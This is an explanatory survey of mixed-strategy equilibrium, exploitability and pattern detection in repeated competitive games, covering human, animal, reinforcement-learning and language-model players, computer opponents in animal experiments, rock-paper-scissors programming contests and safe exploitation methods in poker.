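# Equilibrium play and exploitable patterns in repeated competitive games: people, animals and trained agents

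## What equilibrium requires of a player who meets the same opponent again and again

Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are two-player games of pure competition in which every fixed choice has a reply that beats it, so each player has a reason to be unpredictable. The recommended strategy in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, is to choose at random with exact probabilities that follow from the payoffs. Economists, psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have used such games to test whether real players choose that way, and how much an opponent can gain when they don't. They have studied people, monkeys, chimpanzees, reinforcement-learning programs (software that learns by trial and error from rewards) and language models.

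### The games, their value and exploitability

In matching pennies, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and both reveal their coins at the same time. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Each cell below lists the matcher's points first.

| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Matcher: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

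In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and identical choices tie. The next table shows the row player's points. The column player gets the same number with the opposite sign.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Both are zero-sum games, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. Experimenters often pay 1 for a win and 0 for a loss instead, as in the monkey experiments that Harré (2018) reanalysed in *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games*. This rescaling doesn't change which choice is better.

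A mixed strategy chooses among actions with specified probabilities. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the opponent, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose the matcher shows heads 60 percent of the time. The mismatcher's best response is always to show tails, which wins 60 percent of rounds, but the matcher would then gain by switching to tails as well. The only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability one third.

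In a zero-sum game the equilibrium strategy also comes with a guarantee. Imagine that a player has to announce a mixed strategy in advance and that the opponent then picks the most damaging reply. The most that the player can secure on these terms is the minimax value of the game, V. If u(x, y) is the player's expected payoff from strategy x against strategy y, then

V = max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)].

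The second equality means that announcing first costs nothing, so long as the player announces probabilities and keeps the move itself secret. Both games above have a value of 0. Exploitability is the amount by which a strategy's worst case falls short of the value, which is also what a best-responding opponent earns beyond equilibrium play:

exploitability of x = V − min over y of u(x, y).

A player who picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each loses an average of 0.25 points a round to an opponent who always plays paper. Rock loses in half the rounds (−0.50), paper ties, and scissors wins in a quarter of them (+0.25). The same player would average 0 against constant rock and gain 0.25 a round against constant scissors. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.25 points a round, or about 250 points over a thousand rounds.

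The equilibrium player would not collect those 250 points, because playing each action a third of the time earns an average of exactly 0 against any opponent. Always playing paper does collect them, but it loses a point a round if the rock-lover notices and switches to scissors. *StratFormer* (2026), which describes a program for modelling opponents in poker-like games, starts from this trade-off: equilibrium play is safe but misses possible gains, while a best response to a mistaken opponent model can be highly exploitable.

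Published exploitability figures can mislead in two ways. First, papers on trained agents often score a pair of strategies together by averaging what each player could gain by switching to a best response. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this convention. When the rock-lover faces an equilibrium player, this average is 0.125, while the single-strategy formula gives 0.25. Second, exploitability measures very little besides the worst case. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that a strong chess program with one fatal line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

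Ordinary match results can understate how exploitable a player is. In a test by Timbers and colleagues using Leduc poker, a small research game with six cards, a near-equilibrium program won 0.72 chips a game against a reinforcement-learning agent. An exact best response would have won about 2.4 chips a game against the same agent.

### Why the opponent's payoffs set one's own mix

In equilibrium, a player with a bigger prize on one action does not necessarily choose that action more often, even though the equal probabilities above look like a consequence of symmetry. In the version below, Row wants to match and Column wants to mismatch. The base prize is u, and one of Row's prizes is multiplied by k.

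| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Top** | ku, u | u, 2u |
| **Row: Bottom** | u, 2u | 2u, u |

When k = 2, the game is ordinary matching pennies with the prizes shifted. Let p be the probability that Row plays Top. Column then expects pu + 2(1 − p)u = (2 − p)u from Left and 2pu + (1 − p)u = (1 + p)u from Right. These are equal when p = 1/2, for any k. Let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row expects (1 + (k − 1)q)u from Top and (2 − q)u from Bottom, which are equal when q = 1/k. Raising k from 2 to 8 therefore leaves Row playing Top half the time, while Column goes from playing Left 50 percent of the time to 12.5 percent.

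A player is willing to mix only if both actions earn the same on average, since otherwise the player would always choose the better one. Whether Column's actions earn the same depends on Column's prizes and Row's probabilities, so in equilibrium Column's prizes determine Row's probabilities. If Row always chooses Top to try for the large prize, Column does best by always choosing Right. Row then never wins the large prize and, at k = 8, earns u a round, compared with 1.875u in equilibrium.

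This lets experimenters use the game to distinguish players who respond to their own prizes from players who respond to the opponent's incentives. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had students play it once with a prize of 80, 320 or 44 cents in the critical cell. When the prize was 320 cents, 96 percent of Row players chose Top. Foster (2026) gave the same game to language models in *Do Language Models Mix?*, and researchers have also tested chimpanzees on asymmetric games of this kind.

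Risk aversion cannot explain a departure by Row from playing half and half. Goeree and Holt note that Column faces only two payoff levels, so this mix makes Column indifferent even if Column is risk-averse. The prediction for Column does depend on Row's attitude to risk, because Row faces three payoff levels when k differs from 2. If Row is risk-averse, the equilibrium share of Left at k = 8 rises above 12.5 percent.

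When k differs from 2, the prizes no longer add up to a constant, and the equilibrium mix no longer guarantees a player the equilibrium payoff. At k = 8, a Row player who mixes half and half earns only 1.5u if Column always plays Right, whereas choosing Top one time in eight would secure 1.875u whatever Column did. Mixing half and half still holds Column to 1.5u, so Foster measures exploitation in this game as the opponent's gain over the opponent's own equilibrium payoff.

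### What repetition adds

When a player meets the same opponent repeatedly, the opponent can study past rounds, so the player's choices must be unpredictable from the past as well as have the right frequencies. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) tested these requirements separately on soccer penalty kicks: each action should win equally often, and successive choices should be statistically independent. Choices must also be independent of past outcomes. In the hardest condition in the data that Harré analysed, monkeys played against a computer that searched for links between their next choice and their earlier choices and rewards.

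A player can choose each move with the right frequency and still be predictable. In matching pennies, a player who strictly alternates heads and tails plays each half the time, as equilibrium requires, but loses every round to an opponent who has noticed the pattern.

Win-stay, lose-shift, the habit of repeating a choice after a win and changing it after a loss, is nearly as bad. For the matcher, it means copying the opponent's previous move, an equivalence Harré also uses. A mismatcher who alternates between heads and tails will then win every round, even though the matcher plays each equally often.

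Foster asked six language models to choose between two letters with equal probability while showing them their own earlier choices. Five chose the named letter 49 to 55 percent of the time, but they did this by switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions.

A pattern like this doesn't lower a player's score until the opponent exploits it. If one player alternates and the other always shows heads, each wins half the rounds, although either could win all of them by adapting. An even score is therefore weak evidence that the players are unpredictable, so researchers also run statistical tests on the order of choices.

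*Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) shows how much randomness a player needs in a game of n rounds. In the only equilibrium, each player flips a fresh fair coin every round, which takes n random bits per player. If a player has fewer than n(1 − γ) bits, for some fraction γ, the opponent has a strategy that wins at least γ points a round on average. For example, if a player has fewer than 60 bits for 100 rounds, the opponent can expect to win at least 0.4 points a round.

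The proof constructs the exploiting strategy. The opponent knows the player's rule and lists every sequence of moves it could produce, one for each possible result of the limited coin flips. In each round, the opponent bets on the move that most of the remaining sequences prescribe, then removes the sequences that the actual move contradicts. When nearly all the remaining sequences agree, the opponent is almost certain to win the round. When they split evenly, the opponent expects no profit but halves the list. The list can be halved only a limited number of times, so the player runs out of unpredictable moves before the game ends.

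*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) shows that the need for more randomness as play gets longer extends to every game whose equilibria all give the players only their minimax payoffs. If each player has some equilibrium that gives them more than their minimax payoff, a fixed amount of randomness can be enough however long play lasts.

The result assumes an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the list grows exponentially. Budinich and Fortnow show that if both players must compute in a reasonable time, a short random seed stretched by a cryptographic generator can support a close approximation to equilibrium, provided that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In practice, then, whether a sequence is unpredictable depends on what the opponent can work out, and a program may be able to predict a sequence that a person cannot.

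### Three things that can converge

A claim that a learner "converges to equilibrium" may be about its average play, its current policy, or the actual sequence of its moves. Average play is the mean of the strategies the learner has used over all of training. The current policy is the rule the learner now uses to turn its observations into probabilities over actions.

A program might play heads with probability 0.9 in odd rounds and 0.1 in even rounds. Its average play is half heads and half tails, which has an exploitability of 0, but the policy it uses in each round has an exploitability of 0.8.

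The classical theory describes average play in terms of regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by using the best single action in every round. A no-regret learner keeps its average regret per round near zero. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) restates the central result that, in a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitabilities of the two players' average strategies add up to their combined regret divided by the number of rounds. If each player has a regret of 50 points after 10,000 rounds, the sum is 0.01. This result doesn't cover the strategies in use at any given moment, which can keep cycling while their average settles.

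Convergence of the current policy, called "last-iterate" convergence, is harder to achieve than convergence of average play. Cai and colleagues require a bound that holds in every round, because otherwise a program could play any no-regret method until the second-to-last round, switch to its average at the end, and count as convergent. They also show how to turn a learning process whose average play converges into one whose current policies converge. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) describes research gradually shifting towards this stronger property, and *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) measures the average, the best and the latest strategies separately.

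Whether the sequence of moves is unpredictable is a further question. If a program outputs a probability of one half whatever has happened before, and draws each move with a good random number generator, its sequence will be unpredictable. Researchers can't read off the probabilities for people and animals, so they can examine only the sequence. When they find that overall frequencies lie close to equilibrium, the result describes something like average play and does not show whether an opponent could have predicted the next move.

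### Frozen policies and players that go on learning

It also matters whether the player's policy changes over time. Developers often train an agent and then freeze it, so that its policy no longer changes. A frozen policy may still react to events, as win-stay, lose-shift does when it bases each move on the last result.

Timbers and colleagues use the fact that fixing one agent's policy turns the game into a single-agent problem. The fixed agent becomes part of the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning program can train against it until it finds something close to a best response. Foster adds that if a language model's behaviour is stable, more observations bring an opponent closer to the best response, and that what the opponent learns against one copy could work against others running under similar prompts.

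The exploitability of a learning player's current policy is what a perfectly informed opponent could win in the next round. Multiplying that figure by a thousand does not give the loss over a thousand rounds, because the player changes its policy as it loses. In a zero-sum game, a no-regret learner's total shortfall from the value of the game cannot exceed its regret, because for any sequence of opposing moves, some fixed action would have earned at least that value on average. The best methods keep regret growing no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves the bound on the average shortfall. Many learning rules have no such bound, and an opponent who knows how one of them updates can work out the next policy in advance and prepare a reply.

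## How patterns in play are detected and turned into profit

A test that detects one kind of pattern can miss another completely. For example, three players of matching pennies might each face an opponent who chooses at random. The cycler repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, tails. The repeater makes the previous choice again in 60 percent of rounds. The copier is a matcher who plays win-stay, lose-shift, and so always plays the opponent's previous move. All three play heads half the time, and an opponent who knew their habits could beat any of them.

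| | Cycler | Repeater | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of heads | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Runs (unbroken strings of one choice) in 200 moves; a fair coin averages about 100 | 100 | about 81 | about 100 |
| Three-choice entropy (variety of three-move patterns); maximum 3 bits | 2 bits | 2.94 bits | 3 bits |
| Transfer entropy (what the opponent's last move adds to a prediction); maximum 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
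| Rounds the best predictor could win | 100% | 60% | 100% |

### What each test finds and misses

The simplest check compares overall choice frequencies with the equilibrium ones. A binomial test gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the player's. All three players pass it. The essay *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, by a hobbyist who wrote programs for the game, describes the three-choice equivalent, in which a program that only counts frequencies cannot distinguish an endless rock, paper, scissors cycle from random play.

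With enough data, the same test detects biases too small to help an opponent much. *Neural mechanism for stochastic behaviour during a competitive game* (Soltani, Lee and Wang, 2006) reports that one monkey chose the right-hand target in 48.9 percent of rounds. Over tens of thousands of rounds, that differs significantly from 50 percent, but an opponent who always predicted "left" would have been right only 51.1 percent of the time.

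A runs test checks the order of a player's choices. Too few runs mean the player repeats choices too often, and too many mean the player alternates too often. In 200 flips, a fair coin produces about 100 runs on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the repeater's 81 runs stand out but the cycler's 100 do not.

Conditional probabilities reveal the cycler, which always plays tails after two heads in a row and heads after a tail followed by a head. A test that uses only the player's own past choices still misses the copier, because the copier repeats a random opponent's moves one round later, so its own sequence is also random. A test that also includes outcomes detects the copier, since it always plays heads after winning with heads and tails after losing with heads.

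Detecting patterns that depend on a longer history takes more data. Four past choices can form 16 sequences, but four past choices with their outcomes can form 256. In a session of 500 rounds, each of those 256 sequences occurs about twice, and a two-sided binomial test needs at least six observations to reach the 5 percent level. A session may therefore be too short to reveal a habit that depends on four rounds of choices and rewards.

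Entropy summarises many patterns in one number. Wang, Ortega and colleagues (2022), in *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game*, use the three-choice version. With two options there are eight possible three-choice patterns, and if pattern k makes up a share p(k) of the record, then

entropy = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k).

The maximum of 3 bits means that all eight patterns are equally common. Entropy doesn't show which pattern is overrepresented. Like other tests on a player's own choices, this version misses patterns that depend on the opponent's choices. The copier scores the full 3 bits but would lose every round to an opponent who understood the habit.

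Transfer entropy covers that case. It measures how much one series improves the prediction of another, beyond what the second series' own past already provides. If x is the player's choice and y is the opponent's, then in the one-step form that Harré applied to the monkey data

transfer entropy from y to x = Σ p(xₙ, yₙ, xₙ₊₁) log₂ [p(xₙ₊₁ | xₙ, yₙ) / p(xₙ₊₁ | xₙ)].

The result is 1 bit for the copier, the most that a two-way choice can carry, and 0 for the repeater, who ignores the opponent. The measure therefore has to be read alongside how much a player's choice depends on their own last choice. Harré added the two to get the total information that the last round gives about the next choice.

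In matching pennies, transfer entropy cannot show whether a player is tracking rewards or the opponent's moves, as Harré notes. Anyone who knows their own choice and whether they won can work out the opponent's choice, so the transfer entropy from rewards exactly equals that from the opponent's moves. The one-step form also misses longer memory. Harré tested for this by checking whether the round before last still helped to predict the next choice once the last round was known, and compared the result with estimates from randomised data. The earlier round did help, but only slightly.

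The most direct way to detect patterns in play is to train a predictor on part of the record and test it on the rest. The test needs separate moves because a flexible predictor can fit chance patterns in its training data. The predictor's accuracy also determines the profit from using it. If a correct prediction wins one point and a wrong one loses one, being right 60 percent of the time earns an average of 0.2 points a round.

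A predictor's failure is weak evidence that a player is unpredictable, because a better predictor might succeed. Billings (1999) reported an extreme case in *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, an online discussion of a rock-paper-scissors contest for programs. One entrant, Tim Dierks, had reverse-engineered the contest software's random number generator, and his program won every round against the supposedly unbeatable random player. A predictor's score on recorded moves can also overstate the profit available from a player who is still learning.

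### A profitable pattern at 2.94 bits out of 3

The repeater shows that a player with a high entropy score can still be exploited. A fair coin would produce each of the eight three-choice patterns 12.5 percent of the time. The repeater produces each of the two unbroken patterns (such as heads, heads, heads) 18 percent of the time, each of the two alternating patterns 8 percent, and each of the other four 12 percent. This distribution has an entropy of 2.94 bits, or 98 percent of the maximum. Yet an opponent who predicts a repeat every time wins 60 percent of rounds and loses 40 percent, for a net gain of 200 points over a thousand rounds.

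Entropy and profit diverge because an opponent's profit is proportional to a player's bias, while the drop in entropy is roughly proportional to the square of the bias when it is small. If a player repeats the previous choice with probability 1/2 + ε, the opponent's profit is 2ε a round, but each choice falls short of a full bit by only about 2.9ε². When the repeat rate drops from 60 to 55 percent, the profit halves and the missing entropy shrinks to about a quarter, so entropy understates the profit more as the bias gets smaller.

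Real players show the same gap. The mice in Wang and colleagues' experiment averaged 2.87 bits of entropy but won only 44 percent of rounds against a computer that searched for their habits. A player whose only habit was repeating its last choice would have the same entropy if it repeated about 65 percent of the time. An opponent who always bet on a repeat would gain 0.3 points a round on average against that player.

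How much data does it take to find a 60 percent repeat rate? For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, meaning that it would detect the bias four times in five, the usual approximation gives

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194 observations.

Detecting a repeat rate of 55 percent would take about 780 rounds. Researchers need this much evidence before they report a pattern, but an exploiter can start earlier. Against a player with a fixed habit, betting on whichever outcome has been more common so far makes a profit on average long before the bias is statistically significant. Waiting mainly helps protect against an opponent who might change.

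### The computer opponents built for animal experiments

Neuroscientists turned these tests into a pattern-exploiting opponent, a program that predicts a player's next choice from the record of play and picks the reply that beats it. The monkeys in the experiments that Soltani and colleagues describe played as matchers, looking at one of two targets and getting juice if the computer had picked the same one. They started against algorithm 0, which chose at random and so gave them no reason to avoid patterns. Algorithm 1 then worked through these steps before each round:

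1. It took all of the monkey's choices so far that day and calculated how often the monkey had chosen each target overall, and how often it had done so after the same last one, two, three or four choices as now.
2. It tested each of these five probabilities against one half with a binomial test at the 5 percent level.
3. If none was significant, it chose at random.
4. Otherwise it used the significant probability furthest from one half. If the monkey was likely to pick a target with probability p, the computer picked that target with probability 1 − p.

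Algorithm 2 kept these five tests and added four based on the player's last one to four choices and their rewards. The added tests could detect players like the copier, whom algorithm 1 could not detect. Under algorithm 1, one monkey chose the right-hand target in 51.1 percent of rounds and repeated its last choice in 49.6 percent, but followed win-stay, lose-shift in 73.1 percent.

Wang and colleagues used the same nine tests to look for biases in their mice's choices. If no test was significant, the computer played at random; otherwise, it countered the strongest significant bias. It started each session with an empty record. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* describes a related series of three opponents for rats, the simpler two of which used up to three earlier choices. In *Impulsivity and Emotional Dysregulation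 Predict Choice Behavior During a Mixed-Strategy Game*, adolescents played against an opponent based on algorithm 2 and won or lost ten cents a round.

These opponents exploit only part of a pattern they detect. Suppose algorithm 1 correctly estimates that the repeater repeats with probability 0.6. It then picks the player's previous target in 40 percent of rounds, and the player still wins 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 percent of rounds. An opponent that always bet on a repeat would hold the player to 40 percent. The algorithm gains 0.04 points a round out of a possible 0.2, so an animal's reward rate against it can greatly understate how exploitable the animal is.

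Algorithm 1 is also slow because it tests what follows a left choice separately from what follows a right choice. It therefore needs about 390 rounds, rather than 194, to have the same chance of finding the repeater's habit in either case. Wang and colleagues' mice played an average of 513 rounds a session.

False alarms are also common. Against a perfectly random player, nine independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive 37 percent of the time (somewhat less here, because the tests overlap). Choosing the largest significant deviation makes this worse, since rare histories need extreme percentages to reach significance. Acting on a false alarm doesn't hurt the computer's results against a truly random player, but it makes the computer's own moves more predictable.

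### The exploiter's own risk

Anyone who moves away from equilibrium to exploit a pattern creates a pattern of their own. Suppose the exploiter bets on a repeat with probability c, where c is more than one half. This earns 0.2 × (2c − 1) points a round against the repeater, but loses 2c − 1 points a round against a player who has noticed the exploiter's pattern and changes sides every time. For any such c, each point of expected gain puts five points at risk. Algorithm 1's gentle reply gains 0.04 and risks 0.2, while the full best response gains 0.2 and risks 1.

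A player can also create the pattern on purpose. Suppose a player repeats their previous choice in 120 of 200 rounds while the exploiter is still choosing at random to collect data. The player loses nothing on average. Once the exploiter begins to bet on repeats, the player changes sides in every round and wins each time. If the exploiter keeps betting on whichever outcome is more common in the whole record, the player gains 40 points before the counts of repeats and changes are equal. If the exploiter returns to random play as soon as the bias is no longer significant at the 5 percent level, the player gains about 12 points.

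Entrants in Billings's contest disagreed about whether such a trap could win more than it lost. Lee Daniel Crocker had written a program that played predictably for several turns and then beat the expected reply, a method he called "bait and switch". Jason Hutchens believed that against a good opponent the bait would always lose more than the switch won. David desJardins answered that any opponent whose play isn't random can be led into behaviour that more than makes up for the loss. DesJardins is right if the baiter knows how the opponent learns. In the contest, opponents were anonymous and programs kept no memory of earlier matches, so a baiter had to guess how quickly each opponent would start exploiting the predictable play and how quickly it would adjust after the switch.

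A losing player can fall back on random play, which *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* describes as a "safe default" that reduces the danger of counter-prediction by a strong opponent. Random play prevents further expected losses but cannot win back earlier ones.

### The rock-paper-scissors programming contests

Darse Billings, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, ran the first international contest for rock-paper-scissors programs in 1999 and a second in 2000. Each match had 1,000 rounds, and each program could see all earlier moves by both players in that match. One part of the contest was a round robin in which the size of each win counted, which favoured programs that won by as much as possible against weak opponents. In the other part, the organiser repeatedly eliminated the lowest finishers, which favoured programs that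 could beat strong opponents by any margin. The field also included a standard set of deliberately exploitable "dummy bots", whose algorithms Billings (2000) describes.

Billings refused entries that played at random and told entrants that such a program was guaranteed to finish in the middle anyway. Results from a later online contest, also with 1,000-round matches, support this. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* states that random play wins about half its matches, while the top entries win 80 to 90 percent.

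The basic tool of a contest program is a search of past moves. A string finder looks for earlier points where the preceding few moves match the most recent ones, checks what the opponent did next, and plays the move that beats it. Such a program easily beats a player who repeats a fixed cycle of moves, but an opponent who recognises the program can work out which move it will play and beat it.

A more cautious program picks one of the opponent's past moves at random and counters it. If the opponent has played 30 percent rock, 45 percent paper and 25 percent scissors, the program plays 30 percent paper, 45 percent scissors and 25 percent rock. It gains about 0.03 points a round if the opponent keeps playing this way, while always playing scissors would gain 0.15. But an opponent who knew these percentages could take only 0.15 points a round from it, compared with a full point from a program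 that always played scissors. *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice* calls this method "essentially unexploitable in the limit", which is true if the opponent plays all three moves equally often in the long run, but not while the record is still uneven.

Dan Egnor's program Iocaine Powder, the winner in 1999, dealt with opponents who anticipate its reply. As *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice* explains the method, suppose that a predictor expects the opponent to play rock:

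- The direct reply is paper.
- If the opponent foresees paper, they will play scissors, so the right reply is rock.
- If the opponent foresees rock, they will play paper, so the right reply is scissors.
- If the opponent foresees scissors, they will play rock, and the right reply is paper again.

The chain of "I think that you think" therefore returns to its starting point after three steps, so one prediction gives three candidate moves. Iocaine Powder also ran the same predictor on its own past moves, to estimate what the opponent would expect from it. This gave three more candidates, or six for each predictor. To choose among the candidates, programs of this type score each one by how it would have done in earlier rounds, and play the one that has been doing best. They often give recent rounds more weight so that they can follow an opponent who changes strategy.

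According to the contest report that Boing Boing (2002) quoted, Iocaine Powder won all 25 tournaments of the open competition and finished first in each of the six sets of 25 played among the best programs. By 2000 it had fallen to third, behind Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg and Doug Meserve's Meminator, according to the International Computer Games Association's *Roshambo* page.

The contests show how much a program can win by predicting a particular field of opponents. They do not measure exploitability, because no entrant had to face an opponent built specifically to beat it. A program could also do well with little randomness. Hutchens wrote that his program MegaHAL, which finished third in 1999, used the same algorithm as a data compression program and drew fewer than five random numbers per hundred moves against the seven sample opponents. Anyone who has the source code of such a predictor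 can predict its moves.

### Limiting what an exploiter can lose

The strictest form of safe exploitation would let a player profit from an opponent's mistakes without its expected total for the match ever falling below the value of the game. This is impossible in matching pennies, where the value is zero, so any attempt to exploit the repeater carries some risk. An opponent who knows the exploiter's program can play at random until the exploiter first stops choosing heads and tails with equal probability, make the best reply in that round, and play at random from then on. The exploiter's expected total is then below zero.

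Poker leaves more room for safe exploitation because some mistakes, such as folding the best possible hand, lose money even against an equilibrium player. An exploiter who has gained from such mistakes can risk the expected gain later without falling below the value of the game overall. Only the expected gain counts, because winnings from lucky cards are not evidence of a mistake. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) traces work on this problem to McCracken and Bowling, who in 2004 bounded how much a player using an opponent model could lose relative to the equilibrium guarantee. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) studies repeated games in which a player uses an opponent model and the match history to weigh exploitation against an explicit safety allowance.

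A different method, the restricted Nash response, computes a reply that allows for errors in the exploiter's model of the opponent. The exploiter solves an altered game in which the opponent must follow that model with probability p and can otherwise play freely. The solution is equilibrium play at p = 0 and a best response to the model at p = 1.

In matching pennies this adds little. Gain and risk rise in fixed proportion, so the solution against the repeater is to play half and half until p passes 5/6 and then switch to a full best response. The tradeoff is better in poker. Against one Leduc poker opponent with a strong tendency to call too often, Li and Huang found that p = 0.5 achieved 46 percent of the best response's gain with 6 percent of its exploitability. That calculation assumed the exploiter had a perfect model of the opponent, whereas a real player would have to build a model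 from limited observations.

Li and Huang's method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses, handles the shortage of evidence and the risk separately. The program groups similar situations and counts what the opponent does in each. It gives each frequency a confidence interval that stays valid however often the program checks it, and acts only when the whole interval lies more than 0.10 from the equilibrium frequency. Even then, it assumes the smallest deviation the interval allows. It uses the resulting model to compute a restricted response, then calculates exactly how much a best-responding opponent could win against that response. If that amount exceeds a preset limit, the program tries a more cautious response.

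The last calculation doesn't use the opponent model, so a wrong model can reduce profit but cannot push the expected loss over the budget, even against an opponent who knows the strategy in use. A budget of 0.15 chips a hand still permits an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands.

The tests in Leduc poker ran for 800 hands against each of 24 scripted opponents. Gains are averages over the last fifth of the hands.

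| Method | Gain, chips per hand | Worst exploitability of any strategy played |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best response with full knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half the hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Confidence-scheduled response, budget 0.15 | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Equilibrium until trial hands confirm a profit, then full best response | 0.034 | not calculated |

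The half-and-half mixture gained slightly more than the program with a budget but was over thirteen times as exploitable. Li and Huang also built an opponent that baited the program with a strong pattern and then switched to a best response. Against this opponent, the program lost 0.009 chips a hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

The program gained only about 18 percent of what a fully informed player would have made, because it could not confirm patterns quickly enough. It had difficulty with opponents whose deviations were small and spread over many decisions. Li and Huang estimate that confirming a shift in one frequency from 0.10 to 0.28 takes around a thousand observations. This is far more than the simple test for the repeater needs, because the program monitors 30 frequencies continuously and ignores differences of up to 0.10. A match of 800 hands provides only tens of observations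 for each group of situations. Among 12 opponents of this type, the program found something to exploit in one after 800 hands, in five after 2,400 and in seven after 5,000. The guarantee also depends on calculating an exact best response, which is quick in Leduc poker but impractical in games with very large trees.

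## How people play: laboratory games and professional sport

Barry O'Neill's card game, published in 1987, became a standard laboratory test of whether people play mixed strategies. Each player holds an Ace, a Two, a Three and a Joker, and both show one card at the same time. Player 1 wins if both show Jokers, or if they show different cards and neither is a Joker. Player 2 wins otherwise. The table below shows the winner for each pair of cards.

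| | Player 2: Joker | Player 2: Ace | Player 2: Two | Player 2: Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Joker** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Player 1: Ace** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Player 1: Two** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Player 1: Three** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose Player 2 shows the Joker with probability j and splits the rest equally among the number cards. Player 1 then wins with probability j by showing the Joker and 2(1 − j)/3 by showing a number card. These probabilities are equal when j = 0.4. The calculation for Player 2 gives the same mix. In equilibrium, both players show the Joker 40 percent of the time and each number card 20 percent, and Player 1 wins 40 percent of rounds. A round can only be won or lost, so the prediction doesn't depend on the players' attitudes to risk, as Levitt, List and Reiley point out in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (2009).

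### Good frequencies, predictable order

O'Neill had 25 pairs of students play 105 rounds each. Their pooled choice frequencies came close to equilibrium, which O'Neill took as support for the theory. Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, examined the order of choices in the same data. They found strong serial correlation, and several players' choices depended significantly on their opponent's earlier choices. A player has no reason to study an opponent who plays the equilibrium, so Brown and Rosenthal concluded that the players did not expect equilibrium play. They also found no sign that choices moved towards equilibrium with experience.

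Individual errors can also cancel out in pooled frequencies. In *Minimax Play by Teams*, Okano (2008) ran O'Neill's game with colours instead of cards, because O'Neill's players had favoured the Ace. Eighteen pairs of individuals and 18 pairs of two-person teams played, and teammates could talk before each choice. In both groups, every combination of choices came within about two percentage points of its predicted frequency over the 132 rounds that Okano analysed.

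Individual players, though, strayed further from the equilibrium mix, and their different choices did not win equally often. Some chose all four colours equally. A Player 1 who does this loses 75 percent of rounds to an opponent who always plays the Joker's colour, compared with 60 percent in equilibrium. The teams chose the colours in the right proportions, and their different choices won equally often, but their choices were still serially correlated. Discussion apparently helped teams decide how often to choose each colour, but did much less to make their sequence of choices random.

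In other games even the pooled frequencies are far from equilibrium. In Goeree and Holt's one-round game, 96 percent of Row players chose Top when the prize was 320 cents and 8 percent did when it was 44 cents, although the equilibrium share was 50 percent in both cases. Column players came much closer to equilibrium. In the 320-cent game, 84 percent of them chose Right, compared with an equilibrium share of 87.5 percent.

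The Row players had some reason to choose Top, because it earned an average of 85 cents against the Column players they actually faced, compared with 74 for Bottom. Top paid better only because 16 percent of Column players chose Left, where the large prize was. Column players who chose Right earned 78 cents on average, compared with 60 in equilibrium, and repeated play would have given the others a reason to switch to Right.

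### Why people are predictable

A well-supported psychological explanation for part of this is that people have the wrong idea of what a random sequence looks like. According to research summarised by Okano, the sequences people produce alternate too often, contain too few long runs and use each option about equally often even over short stretches. In matching pennies, someone who has just played heads three times may feel that tails is due, and an opponent who expects the switch can exploit it.

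Limited memory may contribute to the mistaken belief that random sequences normally alternate. Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Randomization and serial dependence in professional tennis matches*, reviews several accounts that combine short-term memory with the statistics of small samples. In four flips of a fair coin, heads followed by tails occurs somewhere in 11 of the 16 possible sequences, but two heads in a row occurs in only 8. The two pairs are equally common overall, but pairs of heads are concentrated in fewer sequences because a run of three heads contains two such pairs. Someone who had learned about chance from short sequences could easily come to expect alternation.

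People can behave more randomly under some conditions. Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, describe earlier experiments in which people produced more random sequences when playing matching pennies than when making up a sequence alone. In another study, participants received repeated feedback on statistical measures of their sequences, and eventually their sequences were indistinguishable from a computer's on those measures. This shows that people can remove a pattern once they have information about it, but their sequences may still have contained patterns that weren't measured.

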